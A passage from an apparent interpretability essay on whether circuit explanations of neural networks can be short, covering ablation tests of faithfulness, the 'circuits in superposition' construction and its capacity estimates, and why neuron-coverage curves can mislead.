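Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages performance. This is good evidence that the nodes matter, but it doesn't show that the remaining nodes are unimportant. They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The successful prediction about long lists is stronger evidence for that particular explanation, because it concerned the unpruned model. But the 16-fold difference in size is between pruned circuits, and it could change under a stricter test.

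### Many small circuits in one model

Even with perfect methods, a full explanation of a model might be long because the model contains thousands of unrelated circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, described how a large network could hold many small networks that together have more neurons than the large one. They extended *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), which had shown how to do this for simple logical operations. The construction works only if few of the small networks are active on any one input. If there are T small networks with n parameters each, and z of them are active on each input, the large network needs roughly z · T · n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

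Suppose a large network contains 10,000 small networks with 1,000 parameters each, and ten are active on each input. An explanation of one input has to cover 10,000 parameters, and an explanation of all inputs has to cover 10 million. Bushnaq and Mendel note that if the small networks have nothing in common, the shortest description of the large network can't be shorter than the shortest descriptions of the small ones added together. Joining explanations gives a shorter one only where circuits share parts or follow a common rule.

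The follow-up, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects a mistake in how errors build up over several layers. For circuits d neurons wide in a network D neurons wide, it puts the maximum number of circuits at approximately

T ≈ D² / (z² · d²),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 10, this gives about 10,000 circuits. They would need ten times as many neurons if each circuit had its own.

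A growth curve for neurons would be very misleading in such a network. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several shared neurons. With ten copies, one circuit occupies 100 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer, and the ten circuits active on a prompt occupy about 1,000. After 44 random prompts, the union would contain about 99% of the neurons but about 4% of the circuits. The curve would look flat even though almost all of the model's circuits had yet to appear.

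Sharing neurons also creates noise, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness in VPD. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each shift the output by 0.001, half up and half down at random. Their combined effect is typically around 0.1, but an optimizer that removes only the ones pushing down would shift the output by 5. When evaluating VPD, the researchers therefore make the optimizer use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so that it can't tune them to the noise on one text. A union of circuits from ordinary prompts isn't chosen to do harm, so its noise should usually be closer to 0.1 than to 5.

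Nobody knows how closely real models resemble this construction. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the theory on a network with hand-set weights and found that it works when T · (d/D)² is below about 0.004. The network holds more circuits than it could with separate neurons only if T is greater than D/d. Both conditions can hold only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit, which left little room for superposition in the small networks tested. Bushnaq and Mendel also caution that real data may not be sparse in the way that would lead a model to learn such circuits.
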